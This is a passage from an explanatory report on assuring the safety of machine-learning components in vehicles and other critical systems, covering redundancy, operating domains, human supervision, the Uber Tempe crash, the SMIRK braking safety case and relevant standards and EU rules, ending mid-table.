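Using different kinds of sensor provides better diversity than using different networks, since low sun that blinds a camera does not affect a radar. According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), this protection works well against a single disturbance but can break down when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines it. It can also break down when sensors shift out of alignment, so that each seems healthy but they place the same object in different positions, or when bad weather and a worn sensor together produce symptoms that look like an ordinary cluttered scene.

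Redundancy may be worth having even when nobody can quantify it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how nuclear plants place a limitation system between the ordinary controls and the shutdown system. The limitation system acts early, so the shutdown system is needed less often. They propose the same arrangement for cars. Suppose the main system classifies an object ahead as an empty cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake would eventually treat the box as an obstacle and stop the car abruptly. A second learned system that treats every unidentified object as an obstacle could have changed lanes long before. The safety argument then depends on the emergency brake, so the arrangement works only for dangers the brake can handle. The second system only has to make emergency braking rare.

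### Limits on where the system may operate

An operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as weather, speed and place. In the fog example, a car that never drives in fog avoids the conditions in which its two detectors fail together. In clear weather, each detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million cases. If a tenth of the misses were shared, this would happen once in 100,000 cases, which is still ten times better than before.

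Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, describes how developers would divide such a domain into scenarios, look for hazards in each, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. They would then deliberately collect training data for each scenario, instead of using whatever data they can get. Learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs like the training data, so if the system operates mostly in a scenario with little training data, its error rate there can be arbitrarily high.

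An operating limit protects only if the system recognises when it has reached the limit. Fog can form within minutes, and a car's sensors may not distinguish ice from a wet road. The car also needs a safe state to enter when it reaches the limit, and stopping in a freeway lane is not safe. Developers also have to anticipate the relevant conditions. Waymo's cars, for example, were operating in their permitted area when they entered flooded roads and closed freeway lanes.

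Bloomfield and Rushby suggest dividing the domain into much smaller pieces, which they call micro-ODDs, and giving each its own conventional guard. In dense traffic, a forward-looking radar that triggers the brakes might be enough. On a freeway, the guard needs to look further ahead, so it might use cameras with conventional image processing and reduce the car's speed. Another component recognises the current driving conditions and selects the guard. That component needs as much assurance as the guards, but Bloomfield and Rushby think its task may be simple enough to do without machine learning. This seems plausible for telling a traffic jam from an open freeway, but much less plausible for telling a wet road from an icy one.

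### Evidence for each condition

Dividing the domain also shows where the evidence is thin. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested this on an object detector trained on BDD100K, a large set of pictures from American roads. They sorted the test pictures by weather and time of day and counted how many of the people in each group the detector found.

| Condition | People in the pictures | Found | Estimated detection rate |
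|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |

The overall figure is almost no guide to performance in fog, because only 22 of the 24,650 people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Five out of 22 is 23 percent. Herd and colleagues report 25 percent because their method starts from a neutral assumption, which counts as much as two additional cases, and updates it with each observation. With so little data, the true rate could be anywhere between about 8 and 45 percent. The method therefore reports uncertainty separately for each condition, and the uncertainty is more than 100 times higher for fog than for clear days. An engineer can then collect more pictures in fog or keep the car off the road when it is foggy.

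The 65 percent detection rate on a clear day is less alarming than it looks. It counts every labelled person in single pictures, whereas a car gets many pictures of a person as it approaches.

Wrong weather labels can ruin the estimate. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog group, to imitate a system that misjudges the weather, the estimate for fog rose. On their numbers, moving only 1 percent of the clear-day cases would double the apparent detection rate in fog, to about 50 percent. They argue that mislabelling only makes the method more like an ordinary average, but an operator who decided to drive in fog because of the false 50 percent would take a risk that the data did not support.

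The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. Five kinds of weather, three light conditions, four road types and two traffic densities give 120 combinations. By the zero-failure formula, showing that the detector misses fewer than one person in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a miss in each combination, or 360,000 in all. Most of these cases would be easy to collect, but the rare combinations, where the detector probably does worst, would take longest.

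### What a component can report about itself

A component can also estimate how likely its own answer is to be right, so that the car slows down when the estimate is low. Such estimates are calibrated if, for example, 99 percent of the decisions that the component makes with 99 percent confidence are correct. Networks are often too confident after training, so developers run them on labelled pictures that were not used in training, compare their confidence with their actual success rate, and rescale the confidence to match.

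Calibration is measured on average, so a detector that is well calibrated in one mix of conditions may be poorly calibrated in another. Suppose a detector makes 10,000 decisions with 99 percent confidence, 100 of them in fog. If 0.5 percent of its decisions in clear weather and half of those in fog are wrong, it makes about 50 errors in each, or 100 in total, so it is perfectly calibrated overall. If the car then moves to a place with fog 20 percent of the time, more than 10 percent of the detector's decisions will be wrong, but its confidence will still be 99 percent.

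Real networks behave similarly. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues increasingly distorted test pictures, for example by blurring them, and compared several ways of estimating uncertainty. Calibration generally got worse as the distortion increased, and good calibration on normal pictures did not guarantee good calibration on distorted ones. Combining several separately trained networks worked best. A car that relies on such estimates would therefore get its least reliable warnings when they matter most.

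Another approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. A typical method compares the network's internal response to a new picture with its responses to the training pictures and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. Dietterich reports major improvements in recent years but adds that "no method can guarantee to detect all novelty". He and Alex Guyer argued in 2022 that many methods detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of something new. If so, an unknown object next to a familiar one, such as an overturned trailer beside a parked car, may not raise an alarm.

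False alarms limit how sensitive such a detector can be. If it flags 1 percent of ordinary pictures and the camera delivers ten a second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour. Designers can make the system wait for several alarms in a row before it reacts, but the car keeps moving meanwhile. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. The detector may flag a harmless car because its colour is unusual, yet raise no alarm when the network misses a pedestrian who looks much like those in the training pictures.

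Bloomfield and Rushby favour a perception system that keeps a model of its surroundings, predicts what the sensors should measure next, and treats a large difference between prediction and measurement as a surprise. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears, a slower process looks for an explanation, such as another vehicle that the system has not detected and that now hides the first. The system can then add the hidden vehicle to the model and move the car to another lane. But this design cannot detect something that its sensors and its model both leave out. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that cannot see white trucks against clouds. It predicts a clear road and its sensors report one, so it detects no problem before the collision.

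### Learning from near misses

A component cannot detect all its own errors, so operators also need to find them afterwards. Dietterich recommends counting anomalies and near misses, because they can reveal a new kind of failure before it causes harm. Near misses also happen more often than accidents, so operators can learn from them sooner.

Near misses involving known hazards are fairly easy to detect. Designers set a safety margin, for example two metres between the car and a pedestrian, and record every time the car enters it or brakes very hard. Dietterich describes a harder case, in which a pedestrian sees the car coming and jumps out of the way. The car passes more than two metres away and records nothing unusual, although only the pedestrian's reaction prevented an accident.

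To find such cases, the system would have to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking, for example by extending their path from the moment before the jump and checking whether the car would have come too close. This requires a model of what people normally do. A runner who stops at the kerb may have been about to stop anyway, and a model that assumes otherwise would report many false near misses. Dietterich considers methods for detecting anomalies mature but says that AI still needs methods for detecting near misses of this kind. Even a good method would miss cases where the car never detected the pedestrian, so operators would also need other tools or people to review the recordings.

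### How well people supervise

People make many mistakes, but seldom the same ones as a neural network, which gives a human supervisor a great advantage over a second network. For example, a driver would not mistake a school bus for an ostrich, as a network has. To prevent harm, however, the supervisor has to notice the error, understand the situation and act in time.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) measured how long drivers need to take over from an automated car when it asks them to. They put 26 people in a simulated automated car travelling at 70 miles an hour, which asked them to take control at random moments, with no emergency. The median takeover took about 4.6 seconds, or about 6.1 seconds if the driver had been reading. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds, in which the car would travel 800 metres. Drivers react faster in urgent situations. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter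 and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds.

In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues warned drivers either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Drivers given five seconds decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse. The average of 2.7 seconds therefore measures how long people take to begin acting, not how long they take to understand the traffic around them again.

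In all these experiments the car alerted the supervisor when it needed help, but a detector that misses a pedestrian gives no alert, so the supervisor has to notice the problem unaided. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps and report the rare occasions when it made a double step. Their detection rate fell by 10 to 15 percent within half an hour and declined further over the rest of the two-hour session.

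Even drivers who watch the road may fail to intervene. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a car on a test track that steered and kept its distance very reliably. After about half an hour the car failed to react to an obstacle in its lane, either a stationary car or a large bag. Twenty-one drivers (28 percent) hit it, although they were looking at it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road but did not prevent these crashes.

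Human supervisors tend to catch a smaller share of errors as a component improves, because they have less to do. Suppose a component makes one dangerous error an hour and an alert supervisor catches 95 percent of them. On average, one error gets through every 20 hours. If developers reduce the rate to one error in 1,000 hours but the supervisor then catches only half, one error gets through every 2,000 hours. The system is 100 times safer, but assuming the old catch rate in the safety argument would have given a factor of 1,000.

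### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a crash in which every substitute for an automatic check failed.

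The car had three kinds of sensor, and its radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 100 metres away and travelling at about 40 miles an hour. It could have stopped within about 36 metres, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s². But the software kept changing how it classified her. Bloomfield and Rushby report that it switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then went to "bicycle", "unknown" and "bicycle" again. According to *Blind Spot*, the system discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it never calculated that she was moving into the car's path. Smart Cities Dive adds that it did not allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Having three kinds of sensor did not help, because one program combined their data and its errors affected the use of all three.

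The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such situations because its developers were worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled hard automatic braking for emergencies, and the manufacturer's own emergency brake was off while the computer drove. Uber relied on the operator to intervene, but the system warned her only about 0.2 seconds before the impact.

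The operator had been driving for about 19 minutes. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video on a mobile device and did not see Herzberg in time. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures to keep them from trusting the automation too much. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of its test cars from two people to one. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

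Uber told the investigators that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own claim, but it fits the timeline, since the sensors had detected her by then. The operator's inattention, often blamed for the crash, was deadly because the design left an error that software could have corrected to a person who had little to do and no useful warning.

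### Where supervision helps

Supervision works better when people have time and make their own judgments. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, published by Kristina Lång and colleagues in 2023, an AI system rated the risk in each mammogram. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms and two read those with the highest risk, whereas two radiologists normally read every one. Radiologists using the system found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.1 with the usual method, and did 44 percent fewer readings. They read mammograms as their regular job rather than waiting for a rare failure, and they did not have to reach a judgment within seconds.

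Having time to check a component's output doesn't by itself make people's judgement independent of it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent. A wrong suggestion therefore often made the human check fail too, which is close to a common-cause failure. Radiologists could reduce this effect by recording their own rating before they see the suggestion, but that would take up some of the time the system was meant to save.

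Designers can also give operators time to find out what has happened before they must act. German nuclear plants follow a rule that automatic systems must control an accident for the first 30 minutes, so that safety does not depend on what the operators do in that period.

EASA has warned that placing a human in the loop is not enough. The experiments suggest that a manufacturer would also have to show that the supervisor has enough time to intervene, can see the situation independently of the component, can override it, and has practised doing so. The operator in Tempe could see the road and override the car, but nothing ensured that she was watching the road.

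A manufacturer should also measure how many errors its supervisors catch. Airports do this for baggage screeners. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener notices, and then reveals that the weapon was not real. This gives screeners regular practice and measures their catch rate. An operator of a learned component could likewise insert known errors into the pictures or plans that a supervisor reviews. Tests of drivers would have to take place in a simulator or on a test track, where people know they are being tested and probably pay more attention than on an ordinary drive.

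## Building the safety argument for a system with a learned component

A guard, an operating limit and an attentive driver each reduce the danger from a learned component, but someone still has to judge whether together they reduce it enough. Developers in many industries set out the reasons for that judgement in an assurance case. It makes claims about properties of the system or its surroundings, and an argument connects those claims to evidence, which consists of observations such as test results. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the argument as a hierarchy in which each claim rests on narrower claims or on evidence, with a single claim at the top. If the top claim is about safety, engineers usually call the assurance case a safety case.

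### An emergency brake in outline

Suppose a manufacturer claims that, on dry roads in daylight and at up to 72 km/h, its camera-based emergency brake stops the car before it hits a pedestrian who was in clear view from 80 metres away. With the braking figures used earlier, the car needs about 43 metres to stop from 72 km/h.

| Claim | Evidence | Objection to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The detector reports the pedestrian while at least 45 metres remain | Tests on labelled pictures and on a track | Did the tests include children, wheelchair users and people in unusual clothes? |
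| After a report, the car stops within 43 metres | Brake tests | What if the tyres are worn? |
| The brake seldom acts without reason | Recordings from ordinary roads | How often is another car close behind? |
| The system recognises when it is outside its stated conditions | Tests at dusk and on wet roads | Can it tell a wet road from a dry one? |

The top claim follows by arithmetic from the claims about detection and stopping distance. The argument includes a claim about needless braking because a system that saved pedestrians by braking constantly would cause other accidents.

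The weak point in the safety argument is the step from test images to the claim that the network detects pedestrians, because nobody can explain why it finds them. Bloomfield and Rushby want an assurance case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would overturn it, and they want reviewers to search for objections that might.

### The SMIRK brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency braking system, published along with its code and data. They believe it was the first fully open safety case for a driver assistance system. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers say nobody should use it in a real car.

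When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera picture. If it finds one, a second network checks whether the picture resembles the training data, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes both checks, and it always brakes at full force.

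The main requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a workshop, the team identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking", or braking for something else. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but noted that the driver can still brake. A driver can do almost nothing about sudden full braking, which can also kill. The team therefore designed SMIRK to leave control to the driver in uncertain cases.

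### Requirements and operating domain

Learning assurance is the evidence that data, training and testing give a learned component its intended behaviour. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, sets out a method with six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage ends with a standard pattern of claims that the developers fill in with their own evidence. Borg and colleagues followed this method for SMIRK, which took 34 separate items even though the brake has one simple task.

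In aviation, EASA's 2024 *Concept Paper* sets learning assurance objectives for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. It also covers human factors and ways to limit the remaining risk. EASA did not present it as definitive guidance.

AMLAS starts from the safety requirements of the whole system and translates them into requirements for the network. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. This becomes a requirement that the box the network draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person.

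The requirements for SMIRK's network include detecting pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 percent accuracy and missing at most 7 percent within 50 metres. The team took the 93 percent figure from an example in AMLAS and based the 7 percent limit on earlier research. They did not calculate either figure from an accepted accident rate, so meeting both does not show that the brake is safe enough. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to state explicitly what risk is acceptable, for example by comparing the system with an existing one.

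The team checked the requirements in a formal inspection. Reviewers from several organisations read the document separately, compared their findings two weeks later and checked the corrections. They noticed that nothing required the network to work regardless of a pedestrian's size or appearance, so the team added a requirement for each.

SMIRK's operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural single-lane road, in clear daylight, without other traffic. At most one pedestrian is present, standing still or moving in a straight line at constant speed. The network has to recognise upright people, but not someone lying on the road.

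### Covering the operating domain

EASA expects test data to cover the whole operating domain but does not specify how to show this. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the range of each variable into intervals, removing combinations of intervals that cannot matter, and checking whether the test data include at least one case of every remaining combination.

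They tried this on VerticalCAS, the open-source system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. They divided its five inputs into 100 intervals for the height difference, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the time until the aircraft are closest, and nine for the previous advice, which gives about 55 million combinations. They then treated the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advice as single values, which left 192,000.

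Stefani and colleagues then used the physics of flight to rule out some combinations. If ten seconds remain and the aircraft can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, it can change its height by about 533 feet. A near-collision means a height difference of less than 100 feet, so aircraft more than 633 feet apart in height cannot get that close in time. Removing these cases and those in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically left 76,416 of the 192,000 combinations, a reduction of 60.2 percent.

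They write that the method keeps every combination relevant to safety, but this is doubtful for three reasons:

- The 60 percent reduction comes after the much larger one from 55 million to 192,000. In the similar ACAS Xu prototype, the previous advice determines which network runs, so a test with one previous advice reveals nothing about the networks used after the others.
- The height limit assumes that the other aircraft flies level. If both can change height at full speed, aircraft up to 1,167 feet apart could still come too close within ten seconds. Stefani and colleagues give the formula for this case but did not need it for their scenarios.
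- Aircraft that are moving apart are safe only if they continue to do so. The network could wrongly advise a pilot who is descending away from another aircraft to climb towards it, and developers need to test for exactly this kind of error.

The existing data contained 1.97 million recorded situations but covered only 2,001 of the 76,416 combinations, or 2.62 percent. The list of the 74,415 missing combinations may be the most useful result, because engineers can turn them into new test scenarios. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, since one test in an interval does not show that the network behaves correctly throughout it.

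SMIRK's team used a weaker criterion to test the complete brake. Their six variables, such as the pedestrian's appearance, direction and distance, give 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 scenarios that were meant to include every pair of values at least once, but six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs, too many for 25 scenarios to cover. Only one figure, a businesswoman, comes straight towards the car, so the team never tested the complete brake with a child doing so. A short program that counts the pairs would have found this error in the safety case.

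### Specifying and checking data

AMLAS asks developers to specify their data as they would any other part of the system. SMIRK's data requirements have four aims:

- **Relevant:** every picture must show a road like those in the operating domain, as the car's own camera would see it.
- **Complete:** the pictures must include all the types of pedestrian, angles and speeds in the domain, at distances from 10 to 100 metres.
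- **Balanced:** the data must represent men and women and different ages fairly.
- **Accurate:** every label must be correct, and each box must fit closely around the whole pedestrian.

The simulator made these requirements easier to meet because it labels every pixel itself. The team generated 616 scenarios for each of eight human figures and 100 more with simple shapes such as cones and spheres. The data came to about 185 gigabytes in all. Automatic checks then compared the distances, positions and colours in the images with the expected ranges.

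The team also compared its simulated pedestrians with the victims of fatal pedestrian accidents in Sweden. Men were 57 percent of the victims but half of SMIRK's pedestrians, because the team deliberately included more women than the accident data suggested. The simulator's only child was a boy and its only road worker was a man, so the team could not include a girl or a female road worker, however carefully it checked the balance.

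Negative examples, meaning pictures without a pedestrian, were harder to provide. A camera on a real road records bins, shadows and animals without anyone planning it, but a simulator contains only what its users put there. SMIRK's network learned to tell people from simple shapes only after the team added pictures of cylinders. Borg and colleagues consider how to specify negative examples for simulated data an open question.

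### Training and verification

AMLAS requires separate data sets for development, the developers' own tests and independent verification. SMIRK's team used different human figures in each, so the network could not pass by recognising figures it had already seen. Engineers from a company that had not helped to develop the network ran the verification, using pictures of a businesswoman, a boy and a construction worker.

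Choosing which trained network to keep is also a safety decision. Training usually produces many versions, and a scoring rule determines which is best. The standard rule for this type of network gives most weight to how precisely its boxes fit the objects it detects. SMIRK's team used a simpler rule that counts a detection as correct if the network's box and the correct box overlap by at least half the area they cover together.

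This definition can be misleading. In one picture, probably only a single pixel of the pedestrian lay below the visible arm, but it made the correct box much larger than the network's. The overlap was therefore only 0.3 and the test counted a false detection, although the car would have been right to brake for a person in its path. The verification results are therefore only indirect evidence about the brake:

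| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of pictures | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of pictures | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m, per picture | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

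The network alone exceeds the limit on false detections, so the safety case depends on the monitor, the second network. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets every requirement with the monitor. But one written requirement is that 99 percent of runs of five pictures be free of repeated misses, while the test allowed repeated misses in 3 percent of runs. The result was 2.3 percent, which passes the test but fails the requirement. Someone may have relaxed the limit for a good reason, but the published safety case does not give one.

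In the simulator, the complete brake reacted at the first possible moment in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, and it never braked in the 13 with simple shapes. The car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and it hit her at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. Both count as successes because the main requirement is to brake, not to prevent the collision. The collisions show that the brake cannot help when a pedestrian appears this close.

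### What the monitor does to a construction worker

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a much smaller set of numbers and then reconstructs the picture from them. It has learned to do this for pictures like those in the training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests that a picture is unfamiliar. If the reconstruction error exceeds a set limit, SMIRK does not brake.

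The monitor served its main purpose by rejecting all the simple shapes in the verification data, but it also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 (92 percent) were pictures of the construction worker. He was the only man in the verification data, and the training data contained nobody in work clothes, so his appearance is the most likely reason.

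Borg and colleagues report these misses only under "males", and the overall figure stays within the 7 percent limit. An assessor who saw only the total might not notice that the monitor was rejecting one kind of person. The misses could also be serious, because once the monitor has rejected an object, SMIRK keeps rejecting it, whatever later pictures show. However, the car braked in time in all four original scenarios that used the worker.

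The monitor also cannot find a pedestrian whom the first network missed, because it examines only the area where that network has already reported one. The team first gave it whole pictures, which looked promising for recognising nightfall or heavy fog, but the background made a cone and a person look too similar. Restricting the monitor to the smaller area removed a possible way for SMIRK to recognise that it had left its operating domain. The monitor is unreliable at close range, so the team turned it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

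### Deployment and monitoring in service

The last stage of AMLAS is to install the network in the system and test them together. Developers usually convert a network to run fast enough on the car's computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits. This can change some of its outputs, so they have to verify the converted version as well. SMIRK ran fast enough in the simulator, taking at most 52 milliseconds per image, but it is written in Python, and Borg and colleagues expect a production version to use another language.

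After deployment, developers need to check whether the conditions they assumed still hold. A network can get worse as its surroundings change, with no obvious fault in the network or the computer it runs on. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how organisations monitor and audit machine learning of all kinds. Many of the studies proposed designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic operating conditions. Monitoring in service may therefore be the part of learning assurance with the least evidence behind it.

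### What the SMIRK case leaves open

Some of SMIRK's gaps come from the simulator. Only the clouds, figures and shapes vary much in its images. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a different one, which may have made the tests easier. In earlier work, some of SMIRK's researchers found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators.

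SMIRK's argument would leave other gaps in a real car because it covers only the learned component and assumes that the hazard analysis for the whole brake is correct. AMLAS is designed this way, and Hawkins and colleagues say that the safety case for the whole system must justify this assumption. They also warn against using AMLAS without other safety standards.

A safety case also needs people who take responsibility for it. Borg and colleagues found industry partners very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The project continued only after the team largely removed the records of which partner contributed what and added disclaimers. This is understandable for a research project, but if a manufacturer did the same, an assessor would find it hard to judge whether the right people had made the decisions.

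Even so, the case is valuable because the team published enough detail for outsiders to check the number of scenario pairs, the 3 percent limit and the construction worker's results.

### How much credit the learned part gets

SMIRK's safety case relies mainly on evidence about the network itself. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the trustworthiness perspective. They contrast it with the dependability perspective, in which the safety case relies on simpler guards around the learned component and little or not at all on the component itself.

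An advantage of the dependability perspective is that engineers can explain why a simple guard works. It suits systems in which a few measurements show whether the state is safe. Nuclear engineers, for instance, don't need a detailed picture of a reactor core, because temperature, pressure, coolant flow and nuclear activity show whether it is within its limits. The perspective is less suited to driving, where no comparable set of measurements shows whether a dark shape beside the road is a child.

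Supporters of the trustworthiness perspective can therefore argue that some trust in a learned component is unavoidable in such cases, so it is better to examine the component thoroughly than to pretend the system doesn't depend on it. Their evidence can reveal real faults, as the construction worker's results show. But it describes how the network behaved in tests without explaining why, so it can't rule out a fault that the tests missed.

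Bloomfield and Rushby favour the dependability perspective, but they see the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum, because many guards need machine learning to perceive their surroundings. Designers could put a simpler guard around such a guard, and keep adding simpler guards until the last one needs no machine learning. They would then state in the assurance case how much credit they take for each layer.

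Suppose a brake is allowed to fail in at most one of 100,000 dangerous encounters. If conventional engineering shows that a guard alone meets this target, the developers need no evidence about the network. They can also split the target, claiming at most one failure in 1,000 for the network and one in 100 for the guard. This requires far fewer tests than showing that the network meets the target alone, but as with two redundant detectors, the two rates can be multiplied only if the network and guard fail independently.

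SMIRK's position on this spectrum differs between its two hazards. The system can brake only after radar, a conventional sensor, detects an object, so the network cannot cause ghost braking when the radar detects nothing. But if the network misses a pedestrian, only the driver can prevent the collision, so the same safety case would be much weaker in a driverless car.

### How AI assurance can go wrong

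*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) identifies three main ways assurance can fail. It can address the wrong risks, use inadequate methods for the right ones, or fail to communicate its claims to the public and others affected. The paper is mainly about safety frameworks for the most capable AI models, but it draws on experience with aircraft and other critical systems.

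Their most useful evidence is about where conventional engineering fails. They report that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, in which a system does not meet its safety requirements. They attribute all the system failures behind such accidents to requirements that did not cover every hazard. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic function pushed the aircraft's nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, a hazard the manufacturer had not dealt with properly.

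This matters for learned components because much current work, including AMLAS, focuses on the component and takes the system's requirements as given. A developer could follow all six AMLAS stages perfectly and still repeat the 737 MAX mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar criticism of the proposal for guaranteed safe AI. By their count, its specification, world model and verifier cover only three of the eight steps in engineering a critical system. The proposal omits, or at best leaves implicit, the three steps they consider the most difficult and failure-prone: hazard analysis, checking the requirements against the hazards, and the overall assurance case.

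They also warn against defining the system too narrowly. Users, operators and the way a company distributes updates can all cause harm, so an argument about the algorithm alone is incomplete. For this reason, the FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but not software on its own. A general certificate for a pedestrian detector would have the same problem, because the detector's errors have different consequences in a car with a driver than in one without.

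### What the technical standards add

Several newer standards and reports deal with the parts of this argument that older safety standards leave out.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in road vehicles that occur although nothing is broken | Full standard since 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Published in 2024 as a publicly available specification |
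| UL 4600 | Safety cases for driverless vehicles and similar products | First published in 2020, revised since |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in safety functions in any industry | Technical report of 2024; work began on a successor, TS 22440 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | In preparation in 2024 |

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for cars, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned in this sense, such as when a detector mistakes a cone for a person. Under this standard, developers test the dangerous scenarios they know of, search for unknown ones and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. It also covers foreseeable misuse by drivers, but not deliberate attacks.

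ISO/PAS 8800 builds on both car standards and adds requirements for learned components, including their data, training and assurance argument. ISO publishes a publicly available specification (PAS) when it needs a document before a full standard is ready. It has to review each PAS within three years and eventually turn it into a standard or withdraw it.

UL 4600 lists in detail the topics that a safety case has to address and sets rules for independent assessment. It does not prescribe a technology or a pass mark. Developers can use it to find hazards they have overlooked, but they have to justify the risk they accept themselves.

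ISO/IEC TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their effect on safety. A learned component may perform a safety function, help engineers develop one, or remain outside it but affect it indirectly, for example by triggering shutdowns more often. The learned plant controller whose monitor belongs in the safety argument falls into the last category. The report also separates AI that existing safety standards can cover from AI that needs additional methods and AI for which no adequate methods are known. Nobody can claim to comply with the report because it contains no requirements, but its successor is meant to include them.

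According to Borg and colleagues, standards such as ISO 21448 set out in general terms what a safety case must contain, but each organisation must decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Two assessors using the same standard could therefore disagree about whether to allow SMIRK repeated misses in 1 or 3 percent of its image sequences.

Aviation needs its own standard because DO-178C expects developers to trace software back to requirements, and nobody can do that for individual weights. Working groups from SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European bodies that write many of the industry's standards, are responsible for the new standard, ARP6983/ED-324. In its 2024 paper, EASA described their work as still under way and planned to use progress on such standards to complete its guidance on how applicants can meet its objectives.

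## What regulators allow and what is in service

A safety case sets out why a system should be acceptable, but a regulator usually decides whether it may go into service. In most sectors, regulators let learned components advise people, or adjust a process that conventional equipment keeps safe. They rarely accept one when nothing else would catch its errors in time, and driverless taxis are the best-known exception.

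### European law on safety components

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and covers most sectors. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. An AI system in a product is high-risk if it is either a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws or such a product itself, and if those laws require an independent body to assess the product.

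The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, redefined "safety component" because companies had trouble telling which systems qualified. A component now qualifies if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, as with an obstacle detector, or if its failure would endanger people, whatever its maker intended. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control do not qualify unless their failure would be dangerous.

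The new definition of a safety component therefore depends on failure tolerance, but it treats tolerance as a yes-or-no question, and some cases will be hard to decide. Suppose a supplier adds a learned controller to an industrial boiler to save fuel and keeps the independent shutdown function. The supplier can argue that the controller only improves performance, because any single mistake ends in a harmless shutdown. But accidents become more frequent if the shutdown function has to act more often, as with the plant controller discussed earlier. The controller's classification may depend on whether an assessor considers one failure or all the failures in the boiler's lifetime.

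The same law also changed which rules apply and when:

| Product or use | Where the AI requirements come from | Date |
|---|---|---|
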